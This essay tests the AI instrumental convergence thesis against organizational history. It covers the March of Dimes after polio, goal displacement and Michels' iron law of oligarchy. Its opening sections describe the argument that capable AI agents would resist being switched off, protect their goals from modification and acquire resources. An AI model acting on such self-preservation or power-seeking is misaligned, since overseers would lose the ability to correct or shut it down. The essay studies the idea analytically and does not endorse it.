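# Self-preservation and growth in organizations as a precedent for instrumental convergence

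## The claim about instrumental goals and why organizations bear on it

Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. According to Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, thousands of volunteers kept up that fight for two decades, until they won. The foundation then took up a different cause instead of closing, and it still operates as the March of Dimes.

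Sociologists, economists and political scientists have long tried to explain why organizations outlast the purposes their founders gave them, and why some add staff and money faster than they add work. Since about 2008, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that almost any capable agent, whatever its ultimate goal, has reason to stay in existence and gather resources, because both help with nearly every goal. This claim is called instrumental convergence. Organizations are not machines, but people design them for a purpose, and they then act in the world for long periods, often after their designers have died. If agents with very different purposes do tend toward survival and growth, organizations are one of the few places where people could already have observed this.

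### The claim as Omohundro and Bostrom put it

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anybody does this for pleasure; people file because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of what they care about. The example also illustrates convergence, because a violinist and a property developer may have no other goal in common and still both file.

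In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies they will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In the abstract (Omohundro 2007), he predicted that such systems will try to model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, and act as rational economic agents. He also predicted that they will protect themselves from harm, their goals from modification, and their measures of success from corruption, and that they will acquire resources and use them efficiently.

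Omohundro's stock example, explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A robot that has been switched off or destroyed plays no more games, so any course of action that leads to this scores very badly by the robot's own standard. A robot able to foresee this will choose a different course. It also has a reason to get more computing power, which would improve its play. Nobody needs to have given it greed or a fear of death. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) also stresses that these drives follow from the assumption that the system acts rationally toward some goal, and that no programmer has to put them in.

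*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the argument to a conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing no chess, then the agent should try to stay on. For an organization, this reasoning applies only if its goal is still unmet and closing would stop the work. A medical charity may not meet the second condition, since other charities may continue the research if it closes, perhaps with the same money and some of the same people.

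Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, later sorted the drives into four groups (self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement) and called them instrumental subgoals. By then Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had given the claim its usual name and a more careful form. His instrumental convergence thesis has two parts. The first is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. Critics such as Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, dispute this inference. Bostrom names five such things: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He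 disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger, and he used the tax return example to make this point.

Bostrom attached qualifications that popular versions of the thesis tend to drop, and several of them bear directly on organizations.

His argument for self-preservation applies to an agent whose goal extends into the future and who could help achieve it by continuing to exist. Humans usually also value their own survival for its own sake. An artificial agent might not, but it could still have an instrumental reason to survive.

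He also considers goal-content integrity to be in a sense more fundamental than survival. An agent needs something with its goals to keep acting, but if the agent is software that can copy itself, that something need not be the original. The organizational counterpart would be a charity that hands its programs and money to a successor with the same mission.

Under the thesis, an agent's reason to acquire resources depends on what it must give up to get them. A very powerful agent that can expand easily might have reason to expand almost without limit, while an agent that cannot, or that has equally strong competitors, may often find further acquisition not worth the effort. Even an agent with a modest goal may have reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there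 are 32 and that each meets the specification, as long as checking does not require it to give up anything it cares about.

### Why organizations are a test

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from the logic of goals and means about agents that did not exist when they wrote. Organizations offer real behavior to compare with that argument. Most have a stated goal, written in a charter, statute or mission statement, and these goals vary enormously, as the thesis requires. A brewery, a chess club and a road safety agency have no final goal in common, so if all three guard their existence and try to expand, the shared behavior needs an explanation that does not depend on their particular missions. Organizations also leave records of budgets, staff numbers, and founding and closing dates, which researchers can use to follow whole populations of organizations over decades.

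Few founders ask for their organization to be permanent, though some do, such as those who set up perpetual endowments. People who establish a body to find a vaccine or run a war economy want the vaccine or the victory. If the body then resists closing, the resistance has a source other than its instructions, as it does for the chess robot in the AI argument.

One difficulty with the comparison is that an organization's stated goals may mislead. Mano's *Nonprofit Goals and Structure* distinguishes official goals, which declare what an organization intends, from operative goals, which concern how it carries out its mission. An agency that appears to have outlived its official goal may still be pursuing an operative one that people find useful, in which case its survival is not puzzling.

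A deeper difficulty is that an organization has no mind of its own. Saying that it seeks to survive is shorthand for what people do in its name, and those people bring final goals unrelated to its mission, such as a secure income, whereas the chess robot's only final goal is chess. Omohundro remarked in his talk that when a collective agent, one made up of many components, behaves irrationally, the cause is often a conflict between parts that are each behaving rationally. For example, if every department head in a ministry sensibly defends a budget, the total can be one that no one would have chosen.

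Omohundro argued that markets and biological evolution both push agents toward rational behavior, because competitors exploit irrational habits. Organizations face competitors too, so they may have acquired their self-protective habits this way, without anyone in them having reasoned about survival. Competitive pressure acts only on weaknesses that a competitor is exploiting at the time, whereas a machine examining its own design could look for weaknesses in advance.

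Some organizations reason better than others. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognize their instrumental reasons, so a badly run firm that neglects its own survival is weak evidence against the thesis. This also makes the thesis harder to refute, because a defender can say that any organization that fails to protect itself did not reason well enough.

### Four processes that could produce survival and growth

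People, competition and reasoning all affect organizations, so it is hard to infer why one has survived or grown just from the fact that it has. At least four processes could be responsible.

The closest counterpart to the chess robot is mission reasoning, the argument that an organization must survive or grow in order to serve its mission. The director of a cancer charity might argue that it should hold reserves because a bankrupt charity funds no research, and hire fundraisers because it could fund more trials with twice the income. No one has to value the charity for its own sake to accept this argument. If mission reasoning drives the effort to survive, that effort should be strong while the work is unfinished and no one else can do it as well. It should fade once the goal is reached or a better-placed organization appears, because closing and passing on the money would then serve the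 mission better. Growth should stop when the next dollar would cost more to raise than it adds. The founders' wording of the mission matters a great deal, because a goal such as "relieve poverty" has no natural stopping point. Even a charity with a finite task, such as wiping out one disease, can use a version of the paperclip argument to justify staying open to watch for the disease's return.

Member interest is what leaders, staff or volunteers personally gain from the organization's survival, including pay, rank, purpose and companionship. The sociologist Robert Merton (1957) described how officials who expect a lifelong career together, with promotion by seniority, come to share a sense of common destiny and may defend their entrenched interests rather than help their clients. He warned against reducing this to material advantage, since officials also take pride in their craft and resist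 changes that others impose on it. If member interest keeps an organization going, how hard members resist closure should depend on what they stand to lose. Resistance should be fierce where people have built careers they could not rebuild elsewhere, and mild where they can easily find an equivalent job. Whether the organization succeeds in its mission should make little difference. Growth should occur wherever it brings promotions or prestige, whether or not more work gets done.

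Selection for persistence is the change in a population that occurs because some members last longer than others, and it requires no one to intend it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand charities open in the same year. Half of them habitually build up reserves and have a 2 percent risk of closing each year. The other half spend whatever comes in and have a 6 percent risk. After thirty years, about 273 of the savers and 78 of the spenders remain, so the savers' share of the population has risen from half to 78 percent. A visitor would find mostly prudent charities, although none had changed its habits, and would not see the many that had closed. Selection therefore predicts that traits favorable to survival become more common among the survivors. It predicts growth only if growing, or being large, helps an organization last.

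Outsiders who depend on an organization can also keep it open, even when its own leaders would be content to close it. Suppliers sell to it, clients use its services, grant recipients live on its money, and a legislator may have one of its offices in the home district. On this account, an organization's survival should depend on how much these outsiders would lose if it closed and how much influence they have. It should be in danger if they stop depending on it, however devoted its staff may be, and it should grow where outsiders profit from its spending.

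The four can operate together, and the people involved have reasons to obscure which are at work. A director afraid of losing a salary will normally talk about the mission, and so will a contractor afraid of losing a contract. What people say in defense of an organization is therefore weak evidence of what sustains it. Cases where the predictions differ are better evidence, such as a mission that is plainly complete or a closure that would leave the staff no worse off.

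### When the goal itself changes

Goal displacement is the process by which a means, such as the organization itself or its rules, comes to be treated as the end. Merton's *Social Structure and Anomie* described the general pattern in 1938, in groups that turn instrumental activities into ends in themselves. His later essay on bureaucracy proposes a mechanism. A bureaucracy needs reliable conduct, so it cultivates devotion to the rules. To be safe, it cultivates more devotion than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than the expected load. Officials then become attached to the rules themselves instead of their purpose, and they apply a rule even in cases its drafters never imagined, where doing so defeats its purpose. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials held that he could not yet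 have his citizenship papers because the expedition to Antarctica, on a ship under the American flag, had interrupted his five years of continuous residence.

Merton was writing about rules, but the same thing can happen to a whole organization. The people who run a society founded to achieve some reform can come to protect the society for its own sake. Outsiders will find this hard to distinguish from mission reasoning, because in both cases the leaders work to keep the organization going. The difference shows only when keeping it going no longer helps the reform.

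Goal succession is the adoption of a new mission after the old one has been achieved or has become irrelevant. It happens openly, whereas goal displacement can go on for years under an unchanged mission statement. *Nonprofit Version 2.0* (Rakesh, 2020) presents research by Sheila Cannon and Karin Kreutzer on whether nonprofits that have succeeded should disappear or adopt a different purpose.

Goal succession seems to conflict with instrumental convergence. Omohundro and Bostrom both list keeping one's final goals intact as an instrumental goal, and Bostrom puts it ahead of survival. An organization that gives up its goal to survive has reversed that order. Displacement may already have made survival its real final goal by the time the mission changed. Or the old mission may have been only a subgoal of something broader, as fighting polio is of improving children's health, and Bostrom expects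 agents to revise their subgoals routinely. Omohundro also allowed for agents under duress. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to take on someone else's goals, and a defeated one would rather keep part of its original goals than be destroyed along with all of them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentions a strategic exception, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honors contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it. A charity that changes course to satisfy a large donor might be acting under duress or strategically, depending on how badly it needed the money.

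## What happened when the March of Dimes had beaten polio

The leaders of the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis began to think about a new mission four years before they completed the old one. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) uses the charity's archives to reconstruct how the change came about. Roosevelt had put his friend and former law partner Basil O'Connor in charge of the foundation. O'Connor, an autocratic leader, built a headquarters and 3,100 county chapters. The foundation funded research on viruses, trained physical therapists and other health workers, and helped polio patients pay for their care. It raised the money in small gifts from tens of millions of people.

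### Planning for the end of polio

In 1951 Jonas Salk, who held a grant from the foundation, began developing a polio vaccine at the University of Pittsburgh. O'Connor assumed that polio would soon be beaten. That year he had lunch with Melvin Glasser, a child-welfare activist he had met while running the American Red Cross. O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors, said that "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete", and asked Glasser to join the foundation and be "in charge of worrying" about its future. Glasser joined in 1953. He, O'Connor and Raymond Barrows, the executive director, considered whether the foundation had to close or could use its volunteers, fundraising and research against another health problem.

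A car company exists to make money, so it loses nothing essential when it replaces one model with another. In O'Connor's comparison, the fight against polio is the product and the organization is the thing worth keeping. But his conduct was less self-protective than his remark. He kept funding the research that would make his organization obsolete, though he could have withheld money from the vaccine if survival had already replaced beating polio as his goal. In 1954 Glasser largely put the planning aside for 18 months to help direct the national trial of Salk's vaccine, in which 1.8 million schoolchildren took part, according to the March of Dimes.

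Before the trial began, Glasser commissioned two opinion studies. He told O'Connor that hundreds of American organizations had changed their function, but none had done so by studying what the public would support and then which needs were unmet. In early 1954 Gallup asked a representative national sample of 2,000 people what they knew about the foundation, how far they would support programs other than polio, and which other health problems they considered important. Gallup also asked chapter leaders and volunteers why they worked with the foundation and what they saw as its weaknesses. Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public about their reasons for supporting the foundation and their loyalty to it.

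Both groups of researchers reported that the foundation was the strongest voluntary health organization in the country and could probably expand into other health programs if it kept its middle-class volunteers and its system of local chapters under a national headquarters. O'Connor concluded that closing such an organization would be "a criminal disservice to the American people". He may have been reasoning from the mission or from attachment to a job he admitted he had come to enjoy, but either way the research supported his conclusion less than he thought. People were answering a hypothetical question at a time when polio still frightened them every summer. None of the questions that Baghdady and Maddock report invited people to say that the foundation should finish its work and close.

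### How O'Connor and his colleagues chose a new disease

Glasser next drew up 28 criteria for judging proposals. The few that Baghdady and Maddock describe mix public need with the foundation's convenience. One essential criterion was that the new problem should threaten people in every region and social class, because, Glasser explained, such a problem suited "the strategy of the small gift and the broad base". He also preferred problems whose solution followed on from the polio program, and disorders that would appeal to volunteers who thought of themselves as a citizen army against disease. To assess need, he compiled statistics on illness and disability, paid special attention to problems that other national agencies were neglecting, and found 16 areas that urgently needed help, including birth defects, juvenile delinquency and alcoholism.

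By the end of 1955 he had a short list of geriatrics, mental health, arthritis and birth defects. In November 1956 he met O'Connor, Barrows and Thomas Rivers in the Bahamas to decide. Rivers had designed the foundation's virus research program.

Glasser considered aging a huge public health concern, but it failed many of his criteria. Rivers feared that the public would associate the foundation only with the problems of old age. O'Connor thought that people saw geriatrics as welfare, that it would bore the chapters, and that it offered no clear path for research.

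Mental illness was a stronger candidate. On the day of the vaccine announcement in April 1955, the press had quoted O'Connor as calling mental health the greatest single problem facing Americans. But in the Bahamas he and his colleagues turned it down. They could apply very little of their existing research to it, and they expected the shame surrounding psychiatric illness to make fundraising difficult. So little was known about promoting mental health that they could not see what the volunteers would do. They also doubted that staff would be content to work with patients who took years to recover or never did.

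Arthritis and birth defects fitted much better. Both conditions crippled children, as polio did, and required similar rehabilitation. Rivers added that a virus might cause arthritis, in which case the foundation's virologists could work on it.

This way of choosing is defensible, because a charity that cannot raise money for a disease, or find anything for its volunteers to do about it, will not relieve much of the suffering it causes. But someone whose main concern was to keep the organization going would think of the same considerations, and because of them the organization passed over the problem that O'Connor himself had ranked first. Roosevelt had built the organization to fight a particular disease, and in 1956 O'Connor was looking for another one for it to fight.

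Arthritis already had a charity, the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation. Its officers twice approached O'Connor about a merger, and the two sides agreed in principle, but the foundation's chapters voted to stay independent. They asked O'Connor to keep out of the field for a year while talks went on. He replied that "individual diseases are not the personal property of individual organizations" and went ahead.

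In January 1958, after the foundation's twentieth anniversary celebration, the founder's widow, Eleanor Roosevelt, wrote in her newspaper column that she was delighted its leaders were treating their achievements "not as an ending, but as a beginning". O'Connor announced the new program that July at a press conference in New York, and volunteer leaders in other cities watched him outline it on closed-circuit television. The organization would shorten its name to the National Foundation and continue to fight polio, while adding arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the central nervous system. O'Connor described it as a force "flexible enough to meet new health problems as they arise".

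The mission that the March of Dimes adopted in 1958 covered arthritis as well as birth defects. It went badly, and by 1964 only the work on birth defects remained. The charity's own history, which its archivist David Rose wrote in 2010, gives the 1958 mission as the prevention of birth defects and does not mention arthritis, which makes the change look like a single step.

### What the change cost

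Contributions reached a high of more than $64 million in 1954. They began to fall sharply as soon as the vaccine succeeded, and revenue was down to $35 million by the time of the 1958 announcement. Much of the loss therefore came before the change of mission and could not have been caused by it. The public thought polio was over, and O'Connor observed that the foundation's income had declined in parallel with the disease. The new program did not stop the fall, which continued until the mid-1960s. Contributions did not regain their 1954 level until the 1980s, and the recovery took even longer after adjusting for inflation.

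Baghdady and Maddock blame the failure on a mission that was too abstract. Everyone had seen what polio did, but people thought of arthritis as an inevitable part of old age, and they knew little about birth defects because families usually kept affected children at home or in institutions.

The chapters suffered first. By 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for polio patients' care. O'Connor had promised in 1958 to keep paying for this care, but he stopped in 1960. Many volunteers found this wrenching because their chapters still saw themselves as part of "the Polio Foundation". Headquarters also merged chapters to save money, but the chapters resisted, and more volunteers left than expected.

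O'Connor put the foundation's available money into research. From 1960 he required every chapter to send a quarter of its net campaign income to a central research fund, and he committed the foundation to help build and run the Salk Institute, a biological research center in California. Over several years he cleared the hospital debt by moving funds from chapters with surpluses to those with deficits. He also hired two doctors for expertise the foundation lacked. William Clark, a rheumatologist, proposed a national network of treatment centers in teaching hospitals, and by late 1964 the foundation was supporting 27 centers for arthritis and 51 for birth defects. Virginia Apgar, who had devised the standard score for assessing newborns, traveled the country explaining birth defects to the public and the foundation's volunteers.

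The quarrel over arthritis ended in 1964. The rheumatologists' professional association had complained of public confusion and duplicated effort, and O'Connor agreed to give up his arthritis program if a suitable single agency could take it on. The older arthritis charity reorganized as the Arthritis Foundation, with Clark as its president. With its arthritis program gone and polio under control in the United States, O'Connor's foundation concentrated on birth defects. Its 1965 campaign brought the first rise in contributions in a decade.

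Baghdady and Maddock credit the recovery largely to this narrower focus. That is plausible, but much else changed in the same few years. The foundation had started to train its volunteers, Apgar had been campaigning since 1959, the treatment centers had given chapters something to show their neighbors, and the worst of the debt crisis had passed. With only one case, nobody can say how much the focus contributed by itself.

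### Why the volunteers stayed

While O'Connor's team was planning, the sociologist David Sills was studying the people who did the foundation's local work. In *The Volunteers* (1957), he asked how they had come to join, what they did, what they got out of it and how they saw the organization. Sklair (1965), in *Participation and Movement Orientation*, summarizes the relevant findings. Sills distinguished the permanent chapters from the March of Dimes, then the name of the annual fundraising drive. Chapter volunteers drew their satisfaction from "service", and those in the drive from "performance". Of the people who had joined, 71 percent saw the foundation as a social movement. Sills thought the volunteers' image of the foundation explained much of their continued interest in it.

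None of these attachments depends on polio itself. A volunteer who joined only to eliminate one disease has no reason to stay once it is gone, but one who enjoys serving neighbors or feels part of a movement can go on to fight the next disease. In his last chapter, Sills considered it extremely likely that the foundation would adjust to success and move on to related activities. Sklair complained, with some justice, that Sills had collected everything he needed to connect the volunteers' motives with the organization's future but never quite did so.

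According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's review of *The Volunteers*, Sills worked for Columbia's Bureau of Applied Social Research, and the bureau and Gallup's institute had supported his study. Glasser had hired the same two organizations to advise on the foundation's expansion, so Sills was not a complete outsider. O'Connor had already chosen the new diseases by the time the book appeared, so Sills was forecasting the success of a change that was well under way.

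The forecast correctly predicted that the organization would survive, but it overestimated how many volunteers would stay, and many left. Even so, his account of their motives helps to explain who left and when. To chapter volunteers, service had meant helping local polio patients, and O'Connor ended that work in 1960. The treatment centers gave the chapters a tangible service to provide again, and hundreds of chapters pooled scarce funds to support a center.

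### The Townsend movement, the temperance union and the YMCA

Sociologists of the 1950s and early 1960s studied several other organizations whose original purpose had run out or lost its appeal. The Townsend movement began in 1934 to win a pension of $200 a month for Americans aged 60 or over. It never got one, and its membership collapsed. Sheldon Messinger's 1955 study of the movement started from the observation that a movement's organization may remain intact long after the movement has lost its impetus. He found that the main concern of leaders and members shifted from carrying out the movement's aims to maintaining the organization, even when this meant sacrificing its central mission. This shift, known as goal displacement, did not lead to a new mission that could win back the lost support.

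The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, responded differently. Joseph Gusfield's 1955 study describes an organization that had lost influence, as the Townsend movement had, though its membership had not fallen as far. According to Sklair, the union changed its doctrine but did not adapt to the society around it or put its own maintenance ahead of its original objectives. He took this to refute the view that a hostile environment is enough to make an organization put survival first. In Bostrom's terms, the union's members protected the integrity of their goal, even though doing so lost them influence.

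The Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) was at the other extreme. Between 1860 and about 1900, its branches argued over evangelism and physical training while formal religious programs lost ground. The association later changed both its programs and its membership criteria. It could do this easily because it depended on paying clients, and because the secretaries who ran its branches had no highly developed ideology and relied on their local boards. Its stated goal of developing character was also broad enough to justify almost any activity.

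Goal succession therefore seems to work best when the people who sustain an organization want something from it that a new mission can also supply. Sklair made the related point that participants in voluntary associations are in effect the customers, so an association's survival usually depends directly on what they want from it. Many polio volunteers wanted service or a movement to belong to, and work on birth defects could eventually provide both, but the temperance campaigners wanted temperance itself.

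A broad purpose helped the YMCA but hurt O'Connor's foundation in 1958, probably because someone who pays for a gymnasium can see what the money buys, while someone who gives a dime to a "flexible force" cannot. An organization that relies on small gifts from strangers probably needs a cause it can explain in a few words.

It also helps if nobody else is already working in the new field. O'Connor had several years of bad feeling with an established charity when he moved into arthritis, but nothing comparable when he moved into birth defects. Finally, an organization has to survive the years after its old supporters leave and before new ones arrive. O'Connor could do that because headquarters had the authority to tax the richer chapters and merge the weaker ones. The officers of the arthritis charity had so little authority that their chapters overruled a merger the officers had already agreed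 to.

These conditions are based on four organizations, all of which survived long enough to attract a sociologist's interest. Other organizations disbanded when their work ended, including the volunteer boards that ran the American military draft in the Second World War.

### Was it right to continue?

A defender of O'Connor's decision could point to its results. *The March of Dimes Foundation*, a short history of the charity, credits it with funding Robert Guthrie, who developed a blood test for newborns that detects phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that can lead to seizures. In the 1970s the charity started a regional system of intensive care units for newborns, and in the 1980s it supported work on a drug that helps premature babies breathe. It later joined a campaign to persuade women to take folic acid, which reduces the risk of birth defects of the brain and spinal cord. The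 share of American women who knew of the vitamin's benefits rose from 4 percent in a 1995 survey to 24 percent by 2004.

Another argument for keeping the foundation is that breaking up a rare fundraising organization would have been wasteful, since someone else would have had to build another. PBS's *Polio Crusade* reports that by 1954 the foundation received nearly half of all donations to health charities, although tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were each a greater threat to public health. On this view, polio had been getting more than its share, and it made sense to redirect the organization toward neglected conditions. O'Connor's handover of the arthritis program and its director also counts in his favor, since a leader who cared only about the size of his organization would have been less willing to give them up.

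The most serious objection is that O'Connor ended aid to people already paralyzed by polio, whom the vaccine could not help, in the same year that he committed money to a new research institute. Donors had given for years to help these patients, and he had promised to continue the aid. If the foundation had decided in 1955 to close, it could have spent its remaining income on the patients and the hospitals that treated them. O'Connor's defenders can answer that income was collapsing anyway, and that a charity that had announced its own closure might have raised even less. That answer has some force, but it doesn't explain why O'Connor put research before the patients.

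Polio had been beaten only in the United States. New cases there had fallen below 1,000 a year by 1962 (Waxman, 2018, *The Inspiring Depression-Era Story of How the 'March of Dimes' Got Its Name*), and none has originated in the country since 1979. The disease continued elsewhere, and other organizations took up the work. Rotary International joined the global fight in 1979 and formed an eradication initiative with UNICEF, the World Health Organization and the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Roosevelt's foundation had reached its goal and needed a new one if the goal was to rid Americans of polio, but it left most of the job undone if the goal was to defeat the disease everywhere.

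On balance, the later work supports the birth defects program more than it supports the way O'Connor arrived at it. Even the case for the program depends on whether Guthrie and the others would have found money elsewhere if the foundation had closed, which nobody can now establish.

The charity took the name March of Dimes Birth Defects Foundation in 1976 and shortened it to March of Dimes Foundation in 2007. Over the same period it widened its aims again, from birth defects to infant mortality and premature birth. In 2003 it began a campaign to cut the rate of premature births by at least 15 percent by 2010. The rate kept rising, and in 2008 the charity extended the campaign to 2020.

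On its website, the March of Dimes now describes its aim as a world of healthy mothers and strong babies. It writes of improving the health of every family on its page for volunteer leaders, and tells them in its *Volunteer Learning Center* that the country faces a serious crisis in maternal and infant health. The need is real, but no vaccine trial could show that this work was complete, so the charity's present leaders are unlikely to face the problem that O'Connor raised with Glasser over lunch.

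## How leaders turn an organization into an end in itself

Four men meeting in the Bahamas decided what the polio foundation and its thousands of volunteers would do after polio. The sociologist Robert Michels had argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that a small group like this comes to control every large organization, even if its members all have an equal vote, and that the group eventually puts the organization's safety ahead of its purpose.

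Michels chose a case that looked unfavorable to his argument. Nobody would be surprised to find a few men running a conservative party. If a few men also ran revolutionary parties, Michels reasoned, the cause had to lie in organization itself. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), which Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) describes as the first socialist party with a million members. Michels had belonged to it from 1902 to 1907. The party claimed to run itself democratically and promised to govern Germany in the same way.

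### How members lose control of their leaders

*Oligarchy*, a reprint of extracts from Michels's book, starts with the difficulty of running a large organization directly. A thousand people can hardly meet often enough to do it, and ten thousand cannot do it at all. Members have to appoint delegates, whom they control closely at first. Early leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, who could not negotiate over wages without written authorization signed by every member. Any member could inspect the accounts, partly so that each would learn enough to take over the leadership. Some early English unions filled posts by rotation or by lot.

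Choosing delegates by lot works only while anyone can do the job. Delegates came to need training in labor law, taxation and parliamentary procedure, and the parties began to provide it. The SPD opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 found jobs in it right after the course, and 40 went back to manual labor. Meanwhile, party congresses referred important questions to committees that met in private, and ordinary members received only summary reports.

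Full-time officials also control much of what members hear. Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* describes how officials in the SPD had information that members lacked and ran the party's newspapers. They could travel at the party's expense to make their case, and they had more practice at speaking and writing than members with day jobs.

By this stage the members cannot easily do without their leaders. Michels considered this dependence the leaders' main source of power, and he collected examples of leaders who exploited it by offering to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a quarrel with the rank and file over a general strike, and voters re-elected 21 of them. He also observed that people who hold a post for some time come to regard it as their property. In a number of German districts, local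 leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress, and the members, whose dues funded the party, rarely objected.

### Why secure leaders make a cautious party

Michels thought that what leaders do in office depends partly on how they earn a living. In the early days of German socialism, the party's local agent kept his ordinary trade and received at most a small, temporary grant. Later agents were professionals who lived on a party salary. According to Drochon, Michels thought that a worker who became an official rose into the lower middle class, brought up his children there, and came to feel more loyal to the party that paid him than to his old workmates.

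An official in this position has a lot to lose if the government suppresses the party, so he has a reason to oppose anything that might provoke a crackdown, even if the party's program calls for revolution. Michels concluded that the party stops being a means and "gradually becomes an end-in-itself". This is goal displacement, though Michels did not think the leaders were corrupt or intended it.

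Michels later used the First World War as an illustration. He argued that European socialist parties had failed to oppose the war because each depended on its own national state for its existence. In the preface to the English edition of *Political parties*, Michels (1915) explains that he wrote the chapter on the war specially for that edition, so he had not predicted the war in 1911 but fitted his theory to it afterwards. The parties would have acted the same way if many of their members had simply supported their own countries.

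The book also contains a less selfish explanation for protecting the party. Michels reports that even the most radical socialists would have the party give up democracy if it conflicted with organization, because they saw organization as the only means of reaching socialism. An official who believed this would guard the party carefully for the sake of its mission, even if he were unpaid. Many of the older German leaders had also lived through the anti-socialist laws, so they knew from experience what a hostile government could do.

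### Two claims in one law

Michels summed up his argument as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", and his conclusion became known as the iron law of oligarchy. It combines two claims. The first, which Shaw and Hill (2014) call structural in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, is that a small group of leaders takes over the organization's machinery of authority. The second, which they call goal transformation, is that these leaders acquire their own interest in preserving the organization and change its goals and activities to suit that interest.

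Oligarchy and caution can each occur without the other. Leaders who have escaped their members' control might use their freedom to pursue the mission more boldly. The sociologist Max Weber, Michels' mentor, made a similar objection in December 1910, in a letter thanking him for an advance copy of his book. Michels had written that power is always conservative, and Weber replied that the power of the Jacobins in the French Revolution had been revolutionary, as was that of the directors of industrial trusts. Drochon suggests that Michels could have answered that neither group was a modern mass party. But in 1917 the Bolsheviks, whose leadership was small and tightly disciplined, overthrew the Russian state. Michels responded in the preface to his 1925 edition that Bolshevism was not a democratic movement, which may be so but doesn't show that oligarchs must be cautious.

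An organization can also become cautious because its members want caution and its leaders follow their wishes. Weber thought Michels was wrong to assume that leaders' and members' interests had to clash. The SPD's ordinary members seem to have cared more about better living conditions than about revolution. If so, the officials who quietly gave up on revolution were representing them fairly well. Weber also doubted that domination ran in only one direction. A shoemaker has power over his customer because he knows how to make shoes, but the customer also has power over the shoemaker because he pays him. Party members have similar power over their leaders because they pay dues.

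Drochon traces Michels' mistake partly to Marxism, which had taught him that workers were revolutionary by nature, and partly to his time as an activist in Marburg, where the party's few members were mostly artisans and independent craftsmen. They deferred to university-educated men like Michels. Many of them worked in printing, and a printers' union turned out to be the best-known exception to his law.

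### The printers' union with two parties

Seymour Martin Lipset was a socialist student when he became interested in Michels. According to *The young Lipset on the iron law of oligarchy* (McGovern, 2010), he wanted to understand why left-wing governments so often failed to carry out substantial social reforms. Michels' book gave him the best explanation he could find, but the International Typographical Union (ITU), a large North American printers' union, did not fit it. Two organized parties competed for office in the union, and members could vote the leadership out.

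Lipset wrote a student paper about this exception in 1943. He later studied it at length with Martin Trow and James Coleman, and they published *Union Democracy* in 1956. Lipset (1988) recalled that they surveyed the New York local and drew separate samples of ordinary members, shop chairmen and the leaders of both parties. They selected print shops rather than individuals so that they could compare men of similar background who worked in different surroundings, such as large and small shops. The main sample had only 434 men, but they found large and consistent differences in behavior between men with similar personal traits who worked in different shops.

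Lipset, Trow and Coleman traced the union's competitive politics to several conditions, and under most of them a step in Michels' argument does not hold. The union had started as a federation of locals that guarded their independence, which made it hard for headquarters to control everything. Printers often worked at night and spent their free time with one another, in clubs and societies that the union's leaders did not run. There they learned to speak and organize, so the incumbents were not the only members with political skills. Each party also had an interest in exposing the other's mistakes. Printers had good pay and high standing, so an officer who lost an election could return to the trade without giving up much of either.

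AcaWiki's *Union democracy*, a summary of the book, describes the book as an extended rebuttal of Michels. The book does rebut the claim that no large organization can escape oligarchy, since one clear exception is enough. But Lipset picked the ITU because he considered it the most democratic labor organization in North America, so the study cannot show how common such exceptions are. A study of one union also cannot show which conditions the union needed to avoid oligarchy and which merely happened to be present.

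The study also provides little evidence about goal displacement. Unlike the fight against polio, a union's work of protecting its members' pay and conditions doesn't run out. The printers' leaders could defend the union and serve its purpose at the same time, so their conduct doesn't show which they would have put first.

### Unpaid leaders on 683 wikis

Shaw and Hill tested the law on wikis, which are websites that their users write and edit together. Many people had hoped that such projects would offer a more democratic way to organize. They studied 683 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia, where anyone could open an account, and had the record of every edit from the company's founding in 2004 until April 2010. Shaw and Hill focused on administrators, the users with formal authority on each wiki, and tested three predictions about what would happen as the number of contributors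 grew.

One prediction was that large wikis would become slower to appoint new administrators. The odds of an appointment fell 19 percent for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of registered contributors, which is roughly a 2.7-fold increase in contributors if the logarithm is natural. A second prediction was that existing administrators would do more of the administrative work. With the total amount of administrative editing held constant, a 1 percent rise in the number of accounts went with a 3 percent rise in existing administrators' contributions to that work.

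These results support the claim about control. Already having enough administrators could explain why a wiki appointed fewer new ones, but not why the existing ones also did more of the work. The administrators were volunteers, so leaders evidently do not need a salary to become entrenched. Michels' account of livelihood may still help explain why paid officials are cautious, but it is not needed to explain why leaders hold on to authority.

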